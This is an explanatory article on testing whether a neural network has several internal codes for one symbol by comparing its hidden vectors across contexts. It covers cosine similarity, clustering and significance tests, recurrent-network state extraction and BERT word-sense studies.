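# Comparing a token's hidden vectors across contexts to find out whether a network has several codes for one symbol

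## Hidden vectors, contexts and what a cluster split is

A neural network that processes language turns each word or word fragment in its input into a list of numbers, called a vector, and then revises the vector according to the surrounding text. The same word therefore ends up with a different vector in nearly every sentence. To study how a network represents a word, researchers can collect the word's vectors from many sentences and measure how similar they are. The network may have a single way of representing the word if the vectors form one group, and several ways if they form several groups. In the second case, what the network learned under one representation may not carry over to another, though researchers disagree about how far this last inference holds.

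### From tokens to hidden vectors

Language models take in text as tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word. English tokens are mostly whole words, but a 12-word German sentence in the textbook comes to 27 tokens. "Symbol" is the wider term for whatever a comparison holds fixed, which is usually a token but sometimes a person or thing that the input never names.

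The transformer, the standard design for large language models, looks up a starting vector for each token in a table and combines it with information about the token's position. It then passes the vectors through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, each of which produces a new vector of the same length at every position. A hidden vector is the list of numbers that one layer produces at one position. BERT, a 2018 model used in much of the research on word senses, has 12 layers in its original version and 768 numbers in each vector. A ten-token sentence therefore gives 120 hidden vectors in BERT, and 12 of them are at the word "bank" if it occurs once.

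The table gives "bank" the same entry every time, so any later difference between two of its hidden vectors comes from the context. Context means everything in the input, other than the symbol itself, that can affect its hidden vector, including its position.

Attention is the step that lets other tokens change a vector. In the simplified version that Jurafsky and Martin explain first, the new vector at a position is a weighted sum of the vector already there and the vectors at earlier positions. Each score is a dot product, computed by multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so the tokens with the highest scores contribute most.

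As a toy example, suppose each vector has only two numbers, the first related to money and the second to water (the coordinates of a real network rarely have such tidy meanings). Let "bank" start at (2, 2), "savings" at (4, 0) and "river" at (0, 4). In the two-token input "river bank", the score of "bank" with itself is 2×2 + 2×2 = 8, and its score with "river" is 2×0 + 2×4 = 8. Equal scores give equal weights, so the new vector at "bank" is the average of (2, 2) and (0, 4), which is (1, 3). In "savings bank" the same arithmetic gives (3, 1). The two vectors for "bank" differ only because the neighbouring word is different.

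Real transformers multiply the vectors by learned matrices before comparing and summing them, run many such sums in parallel, and add the result to the existing vector, whereas the toy version replaces it. Each layer also contains a small network that works on one position at a time. Information from other tokens still reaches "bank" through attention and accumulates layer by layer.

### Why later words cannot change an earlier vector

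Most language models in use today are causal, which means they predict each token from the tokens before it. During training they make this prediction at every position at once, and the task would be trivial if the model could attend to the token it is predicting. A mask therefore blocks attention to later positions, so a token's hidden vector depends only on that token and the ones before it.

Jurafsky and Martin compare "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" with the same sentence ending in "wide". A reader takes "it" to be the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. In a causal model, the vectors at "it" are identical in both sentences at every layer, because they depend only on the first eight words, which are the same. The model can resolve the reference only at later positions. Similarly, "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed" give the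 same vector at "bank". The vectors there can reflect different senses only if a clue comes earlier, as "pond" does in another sentence from the textbook, "I walked along the pond, and noticed one of the trees along the bank".

BERT has no such mask. It learns by filling in missing words, and Jurafsky and Martin describe its attention as covering the entire input, before and after each token. BERT can therefore give "bank" different vectors in the steep and the closed sentence. Much of the evidence on word senses comes from BERT, and a split found there may not appear at the same position in a causal model.

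A causal model also uses the last layer's vector at "bank" to predict the next token, so the vector has to contain more than the meaning of "bank". *Finding the Evidence* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, describes a deep hidden vector as a working memory that holds all the context available at its position. It argues that two occurrences of "therefore" in different chains of reasoning have dissimilar vectors because different intermediate results precede them. It would be odd to conclude from this that "therefore" has two meanings. Low similarity between two vectors of one token is, on its own, weak evidence that the network has two codes for the token.

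### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors drawn as arrows from the same point. It is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction, 0 when they form a right angle and -1 when they point in opposite directions. For the two toy vectors of "bank", (1, 3) and (3, 1), the dot product is 1×3 + 3×1 = 6. Each vector has length √10, so the cosine similarity is 6/10 = 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees.

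Dividing by the lengths makes cosine similarity depend only on direction. For example, (1, 3) and (2, 6) have the same cosine similarity to (3, 1). Jurafsky and Martin show why this is useful with vectors that count how often a word occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer". The vector for "information" is more than twice as long as the one for "digital", yet their cosine similarity is 0.996, compared with 0.018 for "information" and "cherry".

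In trained networks, even unrelated tokens usually have a cosine similarity above 0, because hidden vectors tend to point in similar directions, a tendency called anisotropy. *TextNCA* (2026), a paper on an unusual language model built from cellular automata, gives figures for a single 15-token prompt. The median similarity between arbitrary pairs of tokens rose from 0.22 at the input to 0.43 at the final step. The similarity between "Paris" and "France" rose from 0.48 to 0.57, with higher values in between, but its lead over the median shrank from 0.26 to 0.14. One prompt is little evidence about networks in general, but it shows that a cosine similarity is hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated tokens are at the same layer.

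### Internal codes and cluster splits

An internal code is the pattern of hidden vectors a network uses to represent a symbol across some set of contexts. A network has several codes for "bank" if it represents the word with one pattern in some contexts and a different pattern in others.

A cluster split is a division of one symbol's hidden vectors into groups, where vectors in the same group are more alike than vectors in different groups, by more than a suitable baseline predicts. Suppose we add the word "muddy" to the toy example, with starting vector (1, 3). "Muddy bank" then comes out at (1.5, 2.5), and its cosine similarity is 0.98 to "river bank" and 0.76 to "savings bank". These three vectors are not evidence of a split into watery and financial groups, because some pair will be closest among any three vectors. A serious comparison needs many contexts and an estimate of how much grouping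 would appear without a split.

A cluster split is a geometric property of the vectors, so anyone with access to them can check it. The claim that the network has several codes is an interpretation of the split in terms of how the network works.

### Three things "bank" might do

Suppose a researcher collects a few hundred hidden vectors for "bank" from one layer, using sentences about money and sentences about rivers. The vectors might form two groups, with high similarity within each group, lower similarity across groups, and very few vectors in between. They might form one broad cloud, with clearly financial uses at one end, riverside uses at the other, and snow banks, blood banks and banks of switches in between, so that any dividing line would be arbitrary. Or they might form one tight group, with context changing their direction only slightly.

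The average similarity over all pairs separates the tight group from the others, but it does not distinguish two groups from a cloud. If similarity is 0.8 within each of two equally large groups and 0.4 across them, the average is about 0.6. A cloud with no gap could easily have the same average.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, asked much the same question about whole vocabularies, namely whether a model gives each word endlessly many context-specific vectors or in effect picks from a finite set, with one vector for each sense. BERT's vectors for "bank" are clearly separated by sense to some extent. In *BERT as a Teacher* (2020), researchers took the vector of "bank" from a sentence about getting money and found its six nearest neighbours in a collection of other sentences, all of which were about financial banks. The six nearest to a "bank"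 where someone swam all came from sentences about the edge of a river, canal or stream. These results show that the network does not ignore the word's sense, but the vectors could still form a single cloud, since a point at one end of a cloud also has its nearest neighbours at that end.

Plots of the vectors suggest that a token can have separate groups and gradual variation at once. *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019) plotted six senses of "bank" in two dimensions. In BERT, some senses formed clearly separate clusters, while others shared a larger cluster but occupied mostly different regions of it. In Flair, an older kind of model, most senses were scattered across the whole plot. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) found a similar mixture for "die". Three meanings formed three distinct clusters, but within one of them the points were roughly ordered by how many people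 died.

Closely related senses make the boundaries harder to draw. "Newspaper" can mean the organisation, the printed object or the information in it. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) clustered BERT's vectors for the word and found that the organisation and object uses formed clearly separate clusters, with the information uses divided between them. "Bank" also has finer divisions. *What do you mean, BERT?* (2019) distinguishes the river bank from the financial institution, then the bank as a corporation from the bank as a building, and then nuances specific to one context. The number of groups a researcher finds depends partly on which of these differences the chosen sentences bring out.

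### Fixing a token and fixing an unstated entity

In all these cases the symbol is a word in the input, but a comparison can also hold fixed something the input never mentions. For example, to answer "Where was the author of *Emma* born?" in two steps, a network has to get from *Emma* to Jane Austen and then from Austen to her birthplace. Austen is the bridge entity, the unstated middle item. "Where was the sister of Cassandra Austen born?" has the same bridge entity, so a researcher can check whether the network's hidden vectors for the two questions are alike.

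Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, made this comparison in a small transformer that they trained from scratch on invented facts. Each question gave a starting entity and two relations, such as "author of" and "birthplace of", and the network had to supply the final entity. The question contained no token for the bridge entity, which links the two relations, so the researchers first had to find where the network represented it. They chose the position of the first relation, in the fifth of eight layers, and collected vectors there from questions that shared a bridge entity. Because of causal masking, the vector at that position is the same whatever second relation follows, so a new vector for the same bridge entity can come only from a different pair of starting entity and first relation.

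When the comparison fixes a token, every vector starts from the same entry in the table and context makes them differ. If it instead fixes an unstated entity, the inputs differ from the start, and the network has to make their vectors similar if it is to treat them alike. Ambiguity could also easily explain a split in "bank", which has two meanings. Jane Austen is one person however the input refers to her, so two groups of vectors for her would need another explanation.

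### Why the number of codes matters

Suppose the network has learned Austen's birthplace from sentences that name her, and the layers that retrieve it respond to the vector her name produces. If "the author of *Emma*" produces a sufficiently different vector, those layers may not respond, leaving the network unable to use a fact it has stored. There is some evidence that small networks work this way. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that accuracy on new two-step questions rose as the vectors for an indirect description moved closer to those for the entity itself.

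Researchers interpret a cluster split, or the lack of one, in four main ways. The most direct interpretation is that each cluster is a separate code for the symbol. A second is that a token's vectors vary continuously with context, and apparent clusters are only the denser parts of one cloud. A third, more technical interpretation is that cosine similarity distorts the geometry, because a few extreme coordinates or a direction common to all the vectors can dominate the result. The fourth is that vectors with low cosine similarity may still share a code, if later layers use only what the vectors have in common.

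## How the comparison is carried out

All four interpretations start from the same measurement, which takes only a few lines of code. Researchers make most of their mistakes when choosing the contexts or deciding whether the groups are real.

### Choosing the contexts

The contexts should differ, as far as possible, only in the respect under study. Suppose the financial sentences for "bank" come from news reports and the river sentences from children's stories. The news sentences will be longer, "bank" will tend to come later in them, and the words next to it will be different. Any of these differences could separate the two sets of vectors, and the researcher might wrongly attribute the separation to meaning.

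In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) sorted the vectors of about 210,000 tokens from BERT's last layer into 1,000 clusters, and counted a cluster as matching a property if 90% of its tokens had it. They found 229 clusters that matched a capitalisation pattern and 35 that matched words opening a sentence. These clusters mixed many different words, and some of the capitalised ones were groups of names, so the figures do not measure how far either feature splits a single token's vectors, but they are reason enough to balance both features.

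Neighbouring words are harder to control for, because they often give a symbol its meaning. Dalvi and colleagues found decimal numbers in two separate clusters, one for percentages and one for sums of money. A number before "%" differs from a number before "billion euros" in both its meaning and the next word, and ordinary text rarely varies one without the other. Constructed sentences can change a word's meaning while keeping the nearby words the same. For example, "I walked along the pond and then sat by the bank" and "I paid in some money and then sat by the bank" put "bank" at the same position after the same five words, and only the opening clause differs. However, results from a handful of templates may not carry over to ordinary writing.

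With natural text, researchers can control the mixture of contexts instead. In *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) used an English corpus in which people had labelled words by sense. For each ambiguous word, they made three sets of ten sentences: one with a single sense, one balanced across senses and one drawn at random. The single-sense set is a useful control because it shows how much the vectors vary when the sense stays the same. The most common sense made up 71% of the sentences in the random sets on average, compared with 47% in the balanced sets. A random set of ten may therefore contain only two or three examples of all the other senses combined.

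Comparing different symbols introduces further confounds, such as word frequency. Garí Soler and Apidianaki found that a classifier given only a word's frequency correctly classified words as having one sense or several 77% of the time, while one given the average similarity of a word's BERT vectors was correct 76% of the time. They therefore repeated the comparison on words matched for frequency, and in English the difference in similarity between the two groups remained.

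There is no agreed minimum number of contexts. Ethayarajh left out words that appeared in fewer than five. Five contexts are enough for a rough average but far too few to show that a symbol has several codes. In a causal model, contexts that differ only after the symbol should count as one.

### Choosing the layer and extracting the vectors

A token's vectors may split at one layer and not at another. A researcher who checks all 12 layers of BERT and reports the clearest split has run 12 tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46%. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so the true chance is lower, but still above 5%. Garí Soler and Apidianaki ran their comparison at every layer and corrected the p-values for the number of tests.

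Researchers can instead choose the layer beforehand, using other evidence. Ye and colleagues copied the vector at a given layer and position from one question into another, and checked whether the answer changed to the one implied by the copied bridge entity. The copying worked mainly in the middle layers at the position of the first relation, so they collected their vectors there. This takes more work, but it ensures that the vectors come from somewhere that affects the output.

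Extraction needs no training. The researcher runs the network on each context and saves the vector at the chosen layer and position. If the symbol consists of several tokens, the researcher can average their vectors, as Garí Soler and Apidianaki do, and also Dalvi and colleagues. In a causal model, the last token's vector is another reasonable choice, because the earlier ones cannot reflect the rest of the word. The method and the spelling must be the same in every context. One version of BERT, for example, has separate embedding table entries for the capitalised and lower-case forms of many words, so vectors for "Bank" and "bank" might form two groups only because they started from different entries.

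### The similarity matrix and self-similarity

With *n* vectors in hand, the researcher computes the cosine similarity of every pair and arranges the results in a table with *n* rows and *n* columns, the similarity matrix. Here is one for six contexts in two groups of three, with similarity 0.8 within groups and 0.3 between them:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
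| **A2** | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **A3** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **B1** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **B2** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| **B3** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Each diagonal entry is a vector's similarity to itself, which is always 1, and the entries above the diagonal repeat those below it. For n contexts, that leaves n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs, or 15 for six contexts.

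Self-similarity, the measure that Ethayarajh introduced, is the average over these pairs. For a symbol *w* with vectors v₁ to vₙ at some layer,

SelfSim(w) = [1 / (n² − n)] × Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ cos(vⱼ, vₖ)

The divisor is n² − n rather than half that because the double sum counts every pair twice. In the example, 6 pairs lie within a group and 9 lie between groups, so self-similarity is (6 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.3)/15 = 0.5. Six vectors with a similarity of 0.5 between every pair would have the same self-similarity but no groups. The difference is easy to see in the matrix if the rows for each group are next to each other.

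Some researchers measure each vector's similarity to the centroid, the mean of the vectors, because this takes one comparison per vector instead of one per pair. Like self-similarity, this measure can fail to distinguish vectors that form two groups from vectors that are all equally similar to each other. If all the vectors have length 1, their average similarity to the centroid is √[(1 + (n − 1)s)/n], where n is the number of vectors and *s* is the self-similarity. This average is 0.76 both for the six vectors in two groups and for the six in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5.

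Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by using two scores. They take the centroid of one group of vectors for a bridge entity, then measure how close that group and a second group are to it. In the example, the A vectors have an average similarity of 0.93 to their own centroid, and the B vectors have an average of 0.32. Some of that gap is an artefact, because the centroid is computed from the A vectors. If every pair of vectors had a similarity of 0.5, the scores would still be 0.82 and 0.61. The artefact shrinks as the groups grow, but with only a handful of contexts it is large enough to mislead.

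Ethayarajh adjusts for anisotropy by subtracting the average similarity of randomly chosen words at the same layer. This shifts every entry in the matrix by the same amount, so the gap between 0.8 and 0.3 stays the same and the adjustment cannot create or remove a split. Standardising the coordinates before computing the similarities can create a split or remove one.

### Finding groups

In real data the rows are not in order and the blocks are irregular, so researchers look for groups with an algorithm, usually k-means or agglomerative clustering.

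K-means needs the number of clusters, *k*, in advance. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) describes the standard version. The algorithm picks *k* of the vectors at random as provisional centroids, assigns each vector to its nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its assigned vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimize the total squared distance from vectors to their centroids. The algorithm may stop at a local minimum, so researchers usually run it from several random starts. K-means uses straight-line distance, but if the researcher first scales every vector to length 1, the squared distance between two vectors equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the two measures agree on which pairs are closest.

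Agglomerative clustering can work directly from the similarity matrix. The researcher converts each similarity to a distance, usually 1 minus the cosine similarity. Each vector begins as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. This produces a tree, which the researcher can cut at any level. The linkage rule defines distances involving clusters of more than one vector. Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs with one vector from each cluster, single linkage uses the shortest of these distances, and complete linkage uses the longest. Ward's method chooses the merge that least increases the spread within clusters. In the six-context example, average linkage makes four merges at a distance of 0.2 and the last at 0.7, a jump that indicates two groups.

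Both algorithms divide any set of vectors into as many groups as the researcher specifies, so getting several groups is not evidence that the network has several codes for the symbol.

### The silhouette and the number of clusters

The silhouette is a common score for how well a division into clusters fits the vectors. For each vector, *a* is its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and *b* is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The vector's silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, and the score for the whole division is the average over all vectors. The score runs from −1 to 1. In the six-context example, every vector has *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.7, so the silhouette is (0.7 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.71. If every pair had similarity 0.5, *a* and *b* would be equal and the silhouette would be 0 for any division into two groups of three.

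A common way to choose *k* is to try several values and keep the one with the highest silhouette. Garí Soler and Apidianaki did this with k-means for every *k* from 2 to 10. The search cannot start at 1 because computing *b* requires a second cluster. The procedure therefore always produces at least two clusters, even for a token whose vectors form one compact cloud, which makes it a bad way to find out whether a given word splits at all. It was a reasonable choice for Garí Soler and Apidianaki because they wanted to rank words by how clearly their uses separate, and the silhouette did track how well human judges agreed about those uses.

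A fairly high silhouette is not conclusive either. Six points at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a line are evenly spaced, with no gap to separate them into groups, yet dividing them into the lower three and the upper three gives a silhouette of 0.51. A common rule of thumb treats anything over 0.5 as reasonable evidence of structure. The rule can also miss real clusters in hidden vectors, because these have hundreds of coordinates and silhouettes tend to be lower in such spaces. Dalvi and colleagues tried the silhouette on BERT's vectors, found it unreliable, and set the number of clusters by hand.

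Another traditional method plots the spread within clusters against *k*. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) point out that the spread tends to fall as *k* rises, whatever the data. They call it "statistical folklore" that the right *k* is at the elbow, where the fall levels off.

### Allowing for the answer "one"

The gap statistic, due to Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, makes the elbow method more exact by asking how far the spread would have fallen without any clusters. If W(k) is the spread within *k* clusters, then

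gap(k) = E[log W(k)] − log W(k)

where E is the average over simulated datasets that have no clusters. R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters*, the manual page for a widely used implementation, describes the simulated data as points scattered evenly through a box that matches the range of the real data. The original rule picks the smallest *k* whose gap is at least the gap at k + 1 minus one standard error. Since W(1) is perfectly well defined, the answer can be 1. The software's default rule is slightly different and may give another *k*, so a paper that relies on the gap statistic ought to name the rule.

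An evenly filled box is a crude model of a cloud of hidden vectors, because the vectors' coordinates are correlated. Hennig and Lin (2015), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, argue that rejecting such a simple model is often not evidence of clustering, because the data may have other structure that the model lacks. They propose a one-cluster model, or null model, that includes all the structure researchers would not count as clusters. The researcher fits this model to the data, simulates *m* datasets from it, clusters each exactly as the real data were clustered, and records the silhouette. The p-value is (c + 1)/(m + 1), where *c* is the number of simulated datasets whose silhouette is at least as high as the real one. If 12 of 999 simulations reach it, the p-value is 0.013. A model of evenly spread points would often produce a silhouette as high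 as the 0.51 of the six points on a line, so that figure would not be evidence of a split.

Resampling the real vectors would reproduce any clusters in the data each time, so it can't serve as a null model. Hennig and Lin also use the simulations to choose *k*, picking the value for which the real score exceeds the simulated average by the most standard deviations.

The hard part is choosing the null model. A natural choice for hidden vectors is a normal distribution with the same mean and correlations between coordinates as the data. With 768 coordinates and only a few hundred contexts, there are too few data to estimate those correlations well, so the researcher would first have to reduce the dimensions. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) makes the general point that a non-significant result is easy to interpret (no evidence of real clusters), but a significant one is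 only as convincing as the null model, and rejecting a "straw man" would be easy and uninformative.

The dip test takes a list of single numbers and tests whether their distribution has one peak or several, without modelling the vectors. *Deep Clustering Evaluation* (2024) defines the dip as the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. To get a p-value, the researcher compares the dip with the dips of samples drawn from a uniform distribution, which is the single-peaked distribution hardest to tell from one with several peaks.

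The dip test requires single numbers, so the researcher applies it to the pairwise distances between hidden vectors, which can be taken from the similarity matrix. Ackerman, Adolfsson and Brownstein (2016) use the test on distances in *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation*. Two well-separated clusters produce many short distances and many long ones, with few in between. In the six-context example, there are six distances of 0.2 and nine of 0.7. If the vectors form a single round cloud, the distances form one peak. The number of peaks does not give the number of clusters, because the distances within all clusters form one peak and the distances between clusters form another.

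Ackerman and colleagues tried this on 17,000 simulated datasets. The dip test detected real clusters at least 97.9% of the time and gave no false alarms on single normal clouds, but the data had only 2 to 10 dimensions and the clusters were tidy. A rare second code would also be easy to miss. If 10 of 200 contexts use it, only 9.5% of the pairs lie between the groups, and the peak in their distances may be too small to detect. An older alternative, the Hopkins statistic, compares distances between neighbouring points with those expected of random points. According to *Clusterability-Based Assessment of Potentially Noisy Views for Multi-View Clustering* (2026), it may be unstable and hard to apply in high dimensions.

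A simpler check is to test whether the clusters are stable. The researcher repeatedly draws random subsets of the contexts, clusters each subset, and counts how often the same pairs of contexts are grouped together. Clusters that disappear when a few contexts are left out are probably noise, but stable clusters may still be halves of one long cloud of vectors, because an algorithm tends to cut such a cloud across the middle every time.

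### Testing groups fixed in advance

Sometimes the researcher already has the groups, for example because someone labelled each sentence containing "bank" as financial or riverside before anyone looked at the vectors. The researcher can then skip clustering and check whether vectors with the same label are more alike than vectors with different labels.

A permutation test shuffles the labels to check whether the difference in similarity could be due to chance. In the six-context example, the average similarity is 0.8 within groups and 0.3 between them, a difference of 0.5. If the labels had nothing to do with the vectors, any other assignment of three A labels and three B labels would have been just as likely to give a difference that large. The researcher computes the difference for every assignment, and the p-value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as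 the real one.

There are only ten ways to divide six contexts into two groups of three. The real division has a difference of 0.5 and the other nine all have −0.06, so the p-value is 1/10, the lowest possible with three contexts per group, however clear the split. Four contexts per group allow 35 divisions and a minimum p-value of about 0.03, and ten per group allow 92,378 divisions. For larger groups, researchers usually test a random sample of divisions.

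The shuffling has to apply to the contexts rather than the matrix entries, because the 15 similarities come from only six vectors, and one odd vector affects five of them. An ordinary t-test on the six within-group and nine between-group values would treat them as independent and give a p-value that is too small.

A low p-value means that the vectors differ according to the label, but there may be no gap between the groups. Twenty evenly spaced points, with the lower ten labelled A and the upper ten labelled B, would also give a low p-value. If the financial sentences are all longer than the river sentences, the test cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of meaning.

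### Testing groups found in the same vectors

The same test does not work on groups found by clustering the vectors. A clustering algorithm searches for the division that makes groups compact and far apart, so its division will score better than almost any shuffle, even if the vectors have no structure.

Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) showed how bad the problem is in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. They simulated 100 points from a single cloud, clustered them into three groups and ran a standard test for a difference in means between two of the groups. Over 2,000 repetitions, the p-values were far too small. They then clustered real measurements of gene activity in 600 cells, all of one type. This produced groups of 64, 428 and 108 cells, and the standard test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair.

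A researcher can cluster half the data and test the other half, provided the labels for the second half come from the text alone. For example, if one cluster in the first half comes from sentences about rivers, the researcher can label the second half by whether each sentence is about rivers, then run an ordinary permutation test on those labels. Assigning each vector in the second half to the nearest cluster does not work, because the assignment still uses the vectors' own values. Any cloud of vectors cut in two by location will have different means on the two sides, and Gao and colleagues found that this version of the test also gives far too many false positives.

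Gao and colleagues solve this by considering only datasets that would have produced these same two clusters. The p-value is the proportion of those datasets that would show a difference in means at least this large if the true means were equal. To compute it, they slide the two clusters together or apart along the line joining their means, and work out at which distances the algorithm would still return the same clusters. In one illustration, the observed distance is 4, and the algorithm returns the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The p-value is then the probability that the distance is at least 4, given that it is at least 2.8 and the true means are equal.

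On the 600 cells of one type, this test gave p-values of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. On a mixture of three cell types, it gave p-values below 10⁻²⁷, so it still detects strong differences, but it can miss weaker ones. With measurements of 107 penguins, it detected a difference for only two of the five pairs of clusters that came from different species. Chen and Witten extended the method to k-means, and *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extended it to several clusters at once.

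*Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes the test as checking whether two clusters are truly separate or come from a single cluster, but it checks only whether their true means are equal. The underlying model treats each observation as a true value plus random noise. A network without randomness gives the same vector every time it reads the same context, so all the variation comes from the contexts. If the hidden vectors for "bank" lie along a continuous line from clearly financial to clearly riverside, the two halves of the line have different means, and a sensitive enough test will correctly report a difference even though there is no gap between them.

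## The view that separate clusters are separate codes

The argument that each cluster is a separate code starts from the network's task. A causal language model has to predict different words after a financial "bank" than after the bank of a river. The same vector always produces the same prediction, so the model needs at least two vectors. If its vectors form two groups with little in between, later layers can respond differently to each group and ignore small variations within it. When the groups also match different uses of the word, two codes are the simplest explanation.

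Researchers were making this kind of argument decades before the transformer existed.

### Elman's recurrent network

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in a stream of sentences. A recurrent network reads one word at a time, and its hidden vector depends on the current word and the previous hidden vector. Each hidden vector in Elman's network had 150 numbers. A program combined 29 words into 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate". The network received each word as a list of 0s with a single 1 in a position unique to that word, so the inputs contained no information about which words were alike.

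After training the network, Elman ran the text through it again and saved about 27,000 hidden vectors. He averaged the vectors of each word and applied agglomerative clustering to the 29 averages. The resulting tree separated nouns from verbs, then animate nouns from inanimate ones, then humans from animals.

Averaging hides any split within a word, and it can also create misleading groups. Elman credits Tony Plate with pointing out that hidden vectors depend heavily on the preceding words, and that words of one category tend to follow the same words. The averages for "boy" and "girl" could therefore be close even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman showed how much context contributes when he replaced "man" with an invented word that was not in the training data. Without further training, the new word's average was where the average for "man" had been.

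Elman therefore also clustered all the vectors individually. No occurrence of a word landed in another word's branch of the tree. Within the branch for "boy", occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did occurrences at the end. The two groups required different predictions, since a verb followed "boy" at the start of a sentence, while a noun followed it at the end because every sentence began with a noun.

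The branch for "girl" divided in the same way, which makes the result harder to interpret. Elman describes the vectors for "John" in two contexts as related to each other just as the vectors for "Mary" in those contexts are. If moving from the start to the end of a sentence shifts every noun's vector by the same amount, the network might be adding a code for the position to a single code for the word, which would be simpler than having two codes for every noun.

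### Clusters as the states of a machine

Some tasks require a network to treat one symbol in several ways. Suppose a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to accept strings with an even number of 1s. After any given 1, the count so far may be even or odd, and the right response to the rest of the string depends on which. A finite-state machine solves the problem with two states, "even" and "odd", switching between them only when it reads a 1. A network that works the same way should have two clusters of hidden vectors at the symbol 1.

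Around 1990, several researchers used this idea to recover finite-state machines from trained recurrent networks. They ran a network on many strings, clustered its hidden vectors and treated each cluster as a state. They then recorded which cluster followed each combination of cluster and input symbol. Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, developed one such method for networks that had learned simple languages of 0s and 1s. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* reports that networks trained only on short strings could often correctly classify every test string, up to 1,000 symbols long. This is good evidence for stable internal states, because otherwise small errors in a hidden vector could build up over hundreds of steps.

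The clusters don't always match the states so neatly. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained an Elman network on strings from a finite-state grammar. Their cluster analyses showed that the hidden vectors contained information about the whole path through the grammar. In a later paper, the same three researchers found that the vectors came to correspond to the grammar's states when the network had as few hidden units as possible, but that a network could recognise the grammar perfectly without this correspondence. A network with more hidden units than it needs may therefore have several clusters where the task requires only one state.

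### Kolen's objection and the replies

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that the extracted machine may be an illusion. By the standard definition, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Clustering instead groups vectors that are close together now.

Kolen used a recurrent network with three hidden units that outputs A or B depending on whether the first unit is below zero. He started it from a thousand vectors inside a ball of radius 0.01, which any reasonable clustering would put in one group. At the seventh step, some gave A and others gave B. By the fiftieth, they had spread over the full range of the network's behaviour, and using smaller clusters would only have delayed the spread.

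The result can also depend on how the observer divides the space. Kolen imagines a point moving round a circle at constant speed, and an observer who notes at regular intervals whether it is in the left or the right half. The record repeats a run of "right" followed by a run of "left" of almost the same length. With three regions, it repeats three runs of almost equal length. Kolen collects the possible records from points moving at many different speeds and treats them as a language. With two regions, the language is context-free and too complex for any finite-state machine. With three, it is context-sensitive, which is more complex still, even though the points move exactly as before.

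One reply was to design networks that do have discrete states. Das and Mozer built clustering into training, assuming that the task requires a finite set of states and that the network's actual vectors are noisy versions of them. This makes an extracted machine easier to justify, but it isn't evidence that ordinary networks have discrete states. Later extraction methods focused more on what the network does. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici extracted machines that summarise a network's functional behaviour, and applied their algorithm to a network trained to predict language.

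Kolen limits the objection by accepting that an engineer who wants only the machine, and will throw the network away, need not care how the network works. He also accepts that clustering works for networks without recurrence, because each layer sends neighbouring vectors to neighbouring vectors. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a small difference between two vectors has far fewer steps in which to grow than in Kolen's example. The researcher still influences the result, though, by choosing the number of clusters. Kolen's definition of a state also suggests a stricter standard, under which two clusters are separate codes only if the network goes on to respond to them differently.

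### Word senses in the models of 2018

When BERT appeared in 2018, researchers could study clusters in networks trained on ordinary text and compare them with dictionary senses. *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* tested BERT and two recurrent models from the same year, Flair and ELMo, on sentences in which people had labelled a word's sense. To classify a word in a new sentence, the researchers found the labelled occurrence of that word with the most similar vector and copied its sense. The paper's plots of "bank" showed clearly separate clusters only in BERT.

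On a test with 57 words, this simple method scored 78.6 out of 100 with BERT, 70.7 with ELMo and 68.8 with Flair. Always choosing the most frequent sense scored 59.0, and the best earlier system scored 73.4.

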